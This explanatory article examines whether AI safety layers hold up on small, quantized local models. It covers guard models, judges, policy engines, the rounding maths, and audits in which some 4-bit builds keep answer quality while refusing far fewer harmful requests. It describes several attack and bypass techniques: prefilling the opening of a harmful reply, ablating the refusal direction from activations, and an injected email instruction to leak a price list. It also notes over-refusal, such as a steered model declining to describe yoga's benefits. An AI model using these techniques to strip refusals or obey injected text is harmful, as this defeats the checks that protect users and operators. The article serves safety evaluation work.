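# Do AI safety layers still work when built on small, quantized local models?

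## What a safety scaffold is and what changes when it runs locally

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of stored numbers called weights to choose each one. It sometimes writes things its operator does not want, such as instructions for a weapon or a command that deletes the wrong folder, so operators put checks around it. A safety scaffold is the whole set of these checks, including the model's own refusals, and a layer is any one of them.

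Developers designed and tested most of these layers with large models in data centres, or with weights that take up 16 bits of memory each. Running them locally, on a laptop, a phone or an office server, keeps private text off outside servers, but the machine has far less memory, so whoever sets it up usually picks a compressed copy of a smaller model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies of the ones developers evaluated, and that third parties often make these copies with a single command. A local scaffold may contain several such copies, one writing the answers and others checking them.

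### One message through the scaffold

Suppose an AI office assistant can read email and place orders, and an employee asks it to order the pump recommended in a supplier's latest message.

An input filter checks the request first. The simplest filter is ordinary code that compares the text with a list of fixed patterns and gives the same result on any machine. Many scaffolds instead use a guard model, which is trained only to label messages as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard checks both the user's messages and the main model's replies. Some filters combine code and a model. The gateway in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) starts with pattern matching, then measures how closely the text resembles known kinds of attack, and sends only the borderline cases to a small quantized classifier.

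Even a pure guard model needs code to turn its score into a decision. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a guard called Jev scores each input for harmfulness, and the basic version of the filter blocks inputs that score at or above a threshold. A tiered version blocks inputs at or above an upper threshold and passes those below a lower one. For inputs in between, the main model answers, Jev scores the answer, and the filter blocks it if the score is 0.50 or higher. Because the scores come from a model, compression can change them even when the thresholds in the code stay the same. If the scores fall slightly, the filter lets more through.

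The main model then decides whether to help or refuse, and no code governs that decision. The supplier's email might also contain a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the company's price list. That would be a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an AI agent mistakes for instructions. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current models don't rigorously separate trusted instructions from outside text in the same prompt. Developers train models on examples of such attacks, so resistance to them, like refusal, depends on the model's weights.

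An output check then examines the reply. The checker may again be a guard model, or it may be a judge, which is a general language model prompted to grade another model's output against a rubric. Some checkers receive only the reply, as Jev did, while others, such as Llama Guard, can also take the user's request. The software needs the verdict in a fixed format, such as a single word. If the judge doesn't follow that format, the software can't read the verdict. This is called a parse failure, and how the software handles it determines whether the reply is still sent.

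If the assistant now tries to place the order, the attempt goes to a permission check, which Díaz and colleagues call a policy engine. It sits outside the model and intercepts each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Their example is a spending rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. Quantizing the model doesn't affect how the rule compares a price with these limits. Of the four steps, this is the only one that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

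That independence also means that static rules handle context poorly. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a colleague a summary or stealing data, and a static rule has trouble telling the two apart. A $90 order to a fraudulent supplier would pass the spending rule. Google's approach combines both kinds of layer, since models can catch patterns that no rule-writer foresaw but offer no guarantees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, adds that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. Under that rule, a weakened judge cannot undo a block, though it can still miss a bad action.

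### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values, usually the integers from −8 to 7. To convert decimal weights to these integers, the software assigns one scale to each block of neighbouring weights. In the scheme that Fedorov and colleagues used, the scale is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 7.5. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores it. Multiplying the stored integer by the scale gives the weight the model uses in its calculations.

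Take five weights, the largest of which is −0.60 in absolute terms. The scale is 0.60 ÷ 7.5 = 0.08.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.08 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5.25 | 5 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.18 | −2.25 | −2 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| −0.60 | −7.5 | −8 | −0.64 | −0.04 |
| 0.31 | 3.875 | 4 | 0.32 | +0.01 |

No error here exceeds half a step, 0.04, but the smallest weight has become zero. A single outlier increases the rounding error for the other weights in its block. Had the block also held a weight of 3.0, the scale would have risen to 0.4 and the weight of −0.18 would have become zero as well. Small blocks limit this damage but require storing more scales. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives 32 weights as the typical block size in the older formats of llama.cpp, a widely used program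 for running models on ordinary computers. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

Eight billion weights need 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, 8 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits, not counting the working memory that a conversation uses. Real files are slightly larger because they also hold the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt's copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, came to 16.1 gigabytes at 16 bits, 8.5 in an 8-bit format and 4.9 in a popular 4-bit one. Nominal bit widths are approximate, and the 4-bit file works out at about 4.9 bits per weight, although the text of the same paper gives roughly 4.5 for the format.

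Most local copies come from post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model without training it further. Kurt's 4-bit conversion took 42 seconds on a large server. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so that it can adjust to the errors, but this is slower and needs training data. Rounding has no useful slope for the training algorithm to follow, so Fedorov and colleagues used the standard workaround of ignoring the rounding step when computing how to adjust the weights. OpenAI took a related route with its open models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the company carried out post-training, the stage in which developers normally teach refusal, with most of the weights already at 4.25 bits. These models therefore had a chance to learn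 their refusals with the rounding in place, unlike models quantized after training.

Studies of local models often refer to GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its compression levels have names such as Q8_0 or Q4_K_M. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight. The K marks a newer family that groups 256 weights into a super-block with several scales, and the final S, M or L stands for a small, medium or large variant. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text, called calibration data, to choose the rounded values. In Kaya's experiments, both produced files with the same layout as plain rounding and the same 4.50 bits per weight, but with different values. "The 4-bit version" of a model is therefore ambiguous. A build is one compressed copy of a model, made with a specific method, bit width and settings, and each build has its own pattern of errors relative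 to the 16-bit, full-precision original.

### Distillation, and why the causes get mixed up

A model can also be small from the start. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce text the teacher generated. Fedorov and colleagues trained the student to bring its probabilities for every possible next token closer to the teacher's. If the teacher gives "unsafe" 70% and "safe" 30%, those probabilities include its uncertainty, which the label "unsafe" alone would leave out.

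Their guard model combines several of these techniques. The team started with a Meta model of about 1 billion weights, cut its processing blocks from 16 to 12, and narrowed the ones that remained. They applied 4-bit rounding during training, used an 8-billion-weight guard as the teacher, and cut the list of tokens the model could produce from 128,000 to 20. The file shrank from about 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes. These savings make sense for a phone, where memory is the bottleneck. But if the finished guard misses a message that the 8-billion-weight guard catches, the miss could come from the small starting model, the pruning, the rounding or the distillation.

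An experiment can separate the effects of quantization, distillation and size only by changing one at a time. Comparing the same weights at 16 and 4 bits isolates quantization. Comparing two students of equal size, one trained with a teacher and one without, isolates distillation. Size is harder to isolate because developers rarely train their small and large models in exactly the same way. The best available comparison is usually between models in the same family at equal precision. The distinction also matters to operators. Someone who replaces a hosted model with a 4-bit model of 3 billion weights and sees refusals drop may try an 8-bit build of the same model. That won't help if the model never refused reliably before it was quantized.

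### How a model refuses

A model trained only on general text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards by training it on examples and on ratings of its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after that step on 330 harmful instructions. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version gave none. The chat version opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

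Those stock openings account for much of the models' safety. When the researchers forced the model without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models continued with harmful content more than half the time. The explanation is that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, because it seldom includes a reply that starts badly and then recovers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

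Refusal also has a compact form inside the model. While processing text, a model holds a long list of numbers at each position, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction r in the space of activations. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length one, they removed that direction from every activation x by computing

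x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect: one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information, and found them clearly distinct. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

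This gives reason to suspect that quantization might easily change whether a model refuses. If "I cannot" and "Sure" are almost equally likely to open a reply, a small error spread over all the weights could change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply would follow from that opening. The change could produce either more refusals or fewer, though, and audits of quantized models disagree about what happens in practice.

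### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If the full-precision original declines 90 of 100 and a 4-bit build declines 72, the rate falls from 90% to 72%. That is a drop of 18 percentage points, or 20% of the original rate, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, so a model that declines 10 of 200 has a rate of 5%. It belongs beside the refusal rate because a model that declined every request would have a refusal rate of 100%.

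Layers that flag things can be measured by recall, false-positive rate, precision and F1. Suppose a guard model sees 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, and flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe messages it flags, is 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. For a judge looking for real safety failures, this is called failure recall. The guard's false-positive rate, the share of safe messages it wrongly flags, is 45 ÷ 900 = 5%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 ÷ 125 = 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.71 here.

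F1 depends on the ratio of harmful to safe messages in the test set. If the test set had 100 safe messages instead of 900, the same guard with the same false-positive rate would raise 5 false alarms and its F1 would be 0.86. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore poor evidence about which guard is better.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each label 10 of 100 replies harmful, and they agree on 5 harmful and 85 harmless ones. They agree 90% of the time, but judges labeling at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both numbers are worth having because they can rank results differently, as they do in Kaya's comparison of an automatic judge with human labels. The judge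 matched the human labels on 90% of one chat model's replies, with a kappa of 0.52, and on only 81% of another's, with a higher kappa of 0.60.

### Loud and silent failures

Some compressed models are broken. One of Kaya's GPTQ builds typically gave each token in the original model's replies a probability about 11,000 times lower than the original did. For the AWQ build of the same model, the probability was about 8% lower. Kaya dropped the GPTQ build from the study. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B-Instruct gave invalid answers to 99.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts after compression with a rounding method called SmoothQuant. The share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero, so a monitor that counted only unsafe answers would have recorded an improvement. But anyone who types a question to a model that produces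 gibberish will notice within a minute that something is wrong.

Silent degradation is a loss of safety that an operator's usual checks do not reveal. Those checks mostly measure usefulness: whether the model loads, writes fluent text and scores well on standard tests. Kurt's Q4_K_M build nearly matches the original model on five capability benchmarks, averaging 69.2 against 69.5, but none of the five measures refusal. Kadadekar (2026) makes the same distinction in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. A quality dashboard shows when a build's quality and safety collapse together, but a build whose answers stay good while its refusals disappear is harder to detect.

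Whether a safety loss goes unnoticed therefore depends on how the operator tests the system as well as on the model. A team that reruns a set of harmful requests on every new build would notice a fall in refusals that another team would miss for months. Guard models and judges are harder to monitor than the main model, because a guard that starts missing unsafe messages raises fewer alarms, and the logs look the same as if users had sent fewer unsafe messages.

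## An audit of 51 model versions: answer quality holds while refusal falls

Kadadekar measured quality and safety on the same 51 versions of six open models to find out whether a good quality score can stand in for a safety test. The models, all released in 2023 or 2024, are Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 (2.7 billion), and Mistral-7B.

Forty of the versions are GGUF files at seven levels: 16 bits, Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The other eleven are 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ (the AWQ software could not handle Phi-2). The baseline was the 16-bit version for the four smaller models but only Q8_0 for the two larger ones, so the audit may understate how much the larger models lost to compression. Excluding the six baselines leaves 45 compressed builds.

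Every version answered 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, questions, code and creative writing. The main quality score, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two texts share, and a third score measures the answer's coherence. The safety test had 468 prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), 50 questions that invite common falsehoods and 198 about social stereotypes. The refusal rate covers the 220 harmful requests and jailbreaks.

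Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate is at least 10 points below. A team that runs safety tests only on builds with suspicious quality results would approve such a build. Nine builds met this definition, and Mistral-7B at Q2_K missed it by about a tenth of a point of quality. The table shows their changes from baseline in percentage points.

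| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, counted by keywords | Refusal, counted by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
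| Mistral-7B GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The last column comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the working report behind the paper. A dash marks the two builds that have no judge score in the report's table.

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. The other four, all Qwen models, also refused less, by 14 to 48 points, but their quality fell too, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them. The worst case is the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate on the harmful prompts fell from 93.6% to 25.5% while all three of its quality scores rose.

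Some of the smaller losses could be noise. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion report on safety, says the test could reliably detect refusal changes of 18.3 points or more. Only the first five builds in the table show a change that large, and all five were made with AWQ or GPTQ.

### Counting refusals

The two refusal columns differ because a refusal can be worded in many ways. The keyword counter looks for about 15 typical phrases, while the judge, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, reads the reply. Kadadekar says the primary safety labels come from the judge, but the refusal losses that define the hidden-danger builds match the working report's keyword counts.

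Compression can change how a model words its refusals, and the keyword counter then scores the new wording as compliance. Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K refused 36.8% of the harmful prompts by the keyword count and 97.7% by the judge's. The keyword counter misses many of Mistral-7B's refusals even without heavy compression, because the model tends to open them with phrases such as "I must clarify that I". At Q4_K_M, its refusal rate is 22% by the keyword count and 93% by the judge's.

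With the judge's scores, the three low-bit GGUF builds in the table no longer lose 10 points. Some of the five large AWQ and GPTQ losses shrink, but all remain above 20 points. In Kadadekar's summary by format, the largest judge-scored changes are 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, which the working report attributes partly to Mistral-7B. Of the two findings, only the one about AWQ and GPTQ therefore holds under both counts.

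To check the judge's labels, Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of the safety replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873. Agreement was highest on the stereotype questions (98.0%) and lower on plain harmful requests (91.1%) and jailbreaks (86.1%). The kappas for those last two groups were 0.81 and 0.77, so the overall figure somewhat overstates agreement on the labels that matter most here. When the judges disagreed, Claude was usually stricter, labeling harmful answers with disclaimers as compliance where Gemma labeled them as partial refusals. If Claude's labels are right in those cases, some builds refuse even less than the judge column suggests.

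Kadadekar also reports that none of the ten builds changed category under Claude's labels. This is hard to reconcile with the working report, in which three of the ten already miss the 10-point threshold under the first judge. No human labelled any of the replies, so errors that the two judges share would go undetected.

### Which formats held up

The milder GGUF levels had little effect on refusal. Across all six models, the largest judge-scored change in refusal was 2.6 points at Q8_0, 1.8 at Q6_K and 2.7 at Q5_K_M. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level with a reasonable record, but says each model still needs a review at that level.

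Q4_K_M, the popular 4-bit level, had the same judge-scored maximum of 2.7 points, but Kadadekar rejected one of its six builds. Banterhearts attributes the rejection to truthfulness, not refusal. Phi-2's truthfulness score had moved by 11 points, apparently upward, and the rule rejects a build when any safety score moves by more than 10. That score rests on 50 questions, too few to detect a change smaller than about 28 points. Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M was not rejected. It lost exactly 10.0 points of refusal by keyword and 0.9 points of quality, which meets the hidden-danger rule as the paper words it, but it is missing from the list. The judge found that it refused every harmful prompt, as its baseline had. The case for drawing a line between Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M is therefore weak.

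The gap between Q4_K_M and the other 4-bit methods is much larger, but the software also differed. The GGUF versions, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers. Any difference between their scores and the baselines' could therefore come from the rounding or the software. The working report acknowledges this, but the paper's limitations section doesn't mention it.

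The rise in quality is a reason to suspect the software. Llama-3.2-1B gained about 8 points on BERTScore and more than 25 on ROUGE-L under both AWQ and GPTQ, and rounding errors rarely improve a model that much. Banterhearts suggests that the scores rose because the model was writing long harmful answers instead of short refusals, but the quality scores come from separate prompts for tasks like summaries and code. A difference in how the two programs format prompts or end replies seems at least as likely. Running the 16-bit originals through Transformers on the same prompts would show whether the software is responsible.

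However, software can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers as both an AWQ build and a GPTQ build, but it refused 59.5% of the harmful prompts as the former and 36.4% as the latter, a 23-point difference due to the rounding method. AWQ and GPTQ builds also had fewer bits per weight, about 4 against nearly 5 for Q4_K_M, and Banterhearts used default settings, which determined the rounding without any safety-related sample text.

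### Why a pooled correlation misleads

The quality check might still be useful despite a few bad builds if quality and safety usually fall together. The natural test is to pool all the builds and compute the correlation between the two, but this can mislead, as an invented example with two models shows.

| Build | Quality change | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 8-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, 4-bit | −7 | −20 |
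| Model A, 2-bit | −14 | −40 |
| Model B, 8-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, 4-bit | +4 | −20 |
| Model B, 2-bit | +8 | −40 |

Quality and refusal fall together in model A (correlation +1), while in model B refusal falls as quality rises (correlation −1). Pooling the six builds gives a correlation of +0.17, which describes neither model. A rule that rejects any build whose quality drops by more than 2 points would reject both of model A's damaged builds but accept both of model B's, including the one whose refusal fell by 40 points.

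The audit's models show some of the same pattern. Banterhearts found that the correlation between coherence and refusal was +0.77 across the builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.92 across those of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure, and each of the 36 pairs had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative correlation in at least one other.

Chance alone would produce nearly the same count. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would share a sign only once in 32 tries. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore show mixed signs across models. Each model's correlation also rests on only five to eight builds in the working report. The result therefore can't show that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models. It does count against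 a strong positive link in every model, which would have made the signs agree and which anyone using quality as a stand-in for safety would need. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations are weak and bases the argument on the hidden-danger builds.

### Watching how refusals are worded

The same rewording that confuses a keyword counter may be useful as a warning. The builds that lost the most refusals also tended to word the remaining ones differently, with more varied openings and longer text. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, usually refused with "I can't assist with", but after GPTQ compression its most common opening was "I can't fulfill that". Kadadekar turned this into a screen called the Refusal Template Stability Index, which works as follows:

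1. Send about 100 harmful requests to the baseline and to the compressed build, and collect the refusals.
2. For each set of refusals, compute four numbers: the share that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are distinct, how evenly the refusals spread over the different openings, and their average length.
3. Take the size of the change in each number from baseline to build, ignoring its direction, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 across the 45 builds.
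4. Add up the four results, giving more weight to the ones that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A total below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk.

For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This build scored 0.43. The screen rated 23 of the 45 builds low-risk and sent the other 22, including all ten hidden-danger and near-miss builds, to a direct safety test.

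Comparing refusal rates on the screening prompts did worse, finding eight of the ten. The likely reason is in *Technical Report 163*, a follow-up from the same research programme that lists the screening results for each build. On the screening prompts, Llama-3.2-3B refused *more* often after compression, by 15 points under AWQ and 9 under GPTQ. On the full set of 220 prompts, it refused less often, by 23 and 21 points. If the screening prompts were the 100 plainly harmful requests, as seems likely from the numbers, the whole loss came from the jailbreak prompts, where refusals fell by roughly 50 points. A team that tested only plain requests would have concluded that compression made the model safer. The wording of the model's refusals, though, had changed enough to put both builds above the low-risk cutoff.

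Catching ten out of ten is still weak evidence that the screen would work elsewhere. Kadadekar chose the four measures, their weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds on which the screen was then tested. Kadadekar also removed one build at a time, recomputed the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing build, and the screen again caught all ten. But this check kept the same measures and cutoff, and it left closely related builds in the data. When the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B was removed, for example, the AWQ build and six other builds of the same model remained. The ten builds also come from only five models, so they are not ten independent successes. Even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. *Technical Report 163* states that a broader claim would need tests on model families not used to set the weights, and those tests have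 not happened.

The screen also has practical weaknesses. It measures refusals, so it cannot assess a model that has stopped refusing altogether. When Kadadekar tried it on public data in which one model never refused, the formula returned a score of 0, nominally low risk, and only a separate warning about missing data showed that the score was meaningless. The screen also raises some false alarms. Llama-3.2-1B at Q5_K_M scored 0.12 although its refusal rate had fallen by less than 2 points. Finally, the screen saves only a little work, because someone who has collected 100 replies to harmful requests has already done much of the work of a direct test.

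### Signals inside the model

If an internal measurement could identify a dangerous build, testers would not need to send it harmful requests. Kadadekar tried four measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ builds, comparing each build with its 16-bit original.

Two of them concern the model's confidence: how uncertain it is about the first token of a reply, and how far its probabilities drift overall. Neither separated the hidden-danger builds from the rest. The third was the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that Arditi and colleagues could remove to stop a model refusing. This direction barely moved in any build, including the one that lost 68 points of refusal. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.97 in every case. A model can evidently keep the direction and still fail to use it when given a harmful request. Kaya similarly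 found, with different builds, that shifts along this direction did not predict whether behaviour changed.

The fourth measurement did show an effect. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each examined layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and measured their rounding error. It was 1.39 times that of the other neurons, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in the hidden-danger builds as in the others, so an operator can't use it to identify which build to avoid.

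These failures are less informative than they look, because the comparison included no undamaged 4-bit builds. All eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds had lost at least 12 points of refusal, and four fell outside the hidden-danger category because their quality had dropped too. The comparison therefore tested whether the measurements could distinguish one kind of damaged build from another, with only eleven examples. It could have missed a signal that separates damaged builds from undamaged ones.

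### What an operator can take from it

Kadadekar advises testing quality and safety in parallel, so that a build with a good quality score still gets a safety test. The five large, judge-confirmed losses are enough to support this advice, however much the software contributed to them, because an operator who switches to an AWQ or GPTQ build often switches programs too. The audit tested no repair methods, so it doesn't show how to fix a bad build.

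The audit's rankings of formats deserve more caution because they come from one author's test setup, on models with fewer than 8 billion weights, with English prompts and a single message per conversation. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, and the audit did not test attacks that build up over several messages. Kaya, who ran the originals and most of the 4-bit builds in the same program, found that compression made one model refuse jailbreaks more often and another continue harmful replies more readily.

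## Why audits of 4-bit models disagree

All eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds in Kadadekar's audit refused fewer harmful requests than the original models. Other audits, including one that used AWQ, found little change or more refusals.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models as 16-bit originals, 8-bit GPTQ builds and 4-bit AWQ builds. They also varied the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is, over six values from 0 (always pick the most likely token) to 1. The 161 resulting configurations produced about 322,000 replies, which a panel of six models judged. At 4 bits, attack success, the share of attacks that draw a harmful reply, held steady or fell in seven of the nine models. It clearly rose in SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe of the nine at the start, from 18.5% to 36.0%.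 The results for the other seven models suggest that AWQ does not inherently remove refusals.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared quantization methods directly. An early version of the audit tested two models on 1,067 difficult safety questions. A judge that agreed with human raters 92% of the time labelled the replies, and the table gives the percentage labelled safe.

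| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The audit later covered 66 quantized variants, by Kaya's count, and still no method was consistently the safest.

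### Close calls

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied single decisions instead of overall rates. The margin of a decision is the lead of the model's preferred option over the runner-up, measured in log-probability. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compressing a small decision model, Wu and colleagues propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly along a straight line:

m′ ≈ c · m + b

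Here m is the original margin, m′ is the margin after quantization, and c is usually below 1. The fitted line predicted how often decisions flipped in 16 language models.

Suppose c is 0.8 and b is −0.2. A margin of 2.0 becomes 1.4, which leaves the decision unchanged, but a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.04, so the decision changes to the runner-up. Such flips come from the offset b and from the scatter of individual decisions around the line, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 alone would keep it positive.

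*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, instead treats quantization as random noise that averages about zero, so margins are as likely to grow as to shrink. *Sirius-Tiamat*'s own test fits neither account neatly. At 4 bits, the tested model's margins did not shrink proportionally (c was 1.01), but they shifted downward and scattered widely. The model picks from fixed options and doesn't write text, so the result is weak evidence against Wu and colleagues.

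In all three, the flips happen mainly in close calls. None establishes whether a refusal rate will rise or fall, which depends on how many close calls lie on each side of the line between refusing and complying, and on whether the rounding pushes them in the same direction.

### Why answers flip while the rate stays put

Kaya measured how often borderline replies flip between refusal and compliance when almost nothing has changed. The study used three chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and a stress test of 562 harmful requests. Kaya supplied the first few tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which leaves many replies borderline.

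When Kaya reran the same 16-bit weights on 100 of these prompts, the two models checked gave identical text every time. By the usual measure, the 8-bit builds were nearly perfect copies, assigning almost exactly the same probability to the originals' harmless replies as the originals did. Yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of their stress-test replies matched the originals token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, a share Kaya calls churn. The overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within the noise.

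Kaya attributes the flips to the models always choosing the most likely next token. A tiny rounding error could reverse the ranking of two candidates with probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and the quantized model could then refuse a request that the original complied with, or comply with one that the original refused.

Churn counts the flips in both directions, while the change in the rate counts only the difference between them. If a prompts turn from harmful to harmless and b prompts turn from harmless to harmful, out of n, then

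churn = (a + b) / n  and  shift = (b − a) / n

Kaya's 4-bit builds show the difference between churn and shift. In Llama-3.2-3B, 104 of the 562 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so churn was 18.5% and shift was zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, 101 labels changed, 68 to harmful and 33 to harmless. Churn was almost the same, at 18.0%, but the harmful rate rose by 6.2 percentage points. Kaya tested whether a fair coin could plausibly produce a split like 68 to 33, leaving out the prompts on which both builds got the same label.

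*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found a similar cancellation after compressing the working memory a model keeps during a conversation, but not its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusals on 320 harmful prompts fell only from about 114 to 107. But it complied with about 23 of the prompts it had originally refused, so it must have refused about 16 that it hadn't refused before. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of social bias. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to flip than confident ones.

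A model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and answer it on another even without quantization. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four unmodified models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts were refused under some combinations and answered under others. When Kaya used random token sampling, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. An audit that lists harmful requests the original refused and the 4-bit build answered therefore shows very little, because a second run of the original would also answer some requests that the first run refused.

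Some 8-bit builds do change the refusal rate. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds the activations. With this method, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate was about 10 percentage points higher than at 16 bits. Its individual answers also depended on which prompts the computer processed together. Shuffling the prompts changed the refusal label on 35 of 520, compared with one at 16 bits. The 10-point rise appeared in both orders.

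### Two shifts in opposite directions

Because single labels are this unstable, Kaya compared rates. Kaya ran each 4-bit build on the same prompts as its original, and used an 8-bit build of the same model to gauge how much the rates would move after a nearly harmless change. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry. The standard 4-bit build used plain rounding in blocks of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers.

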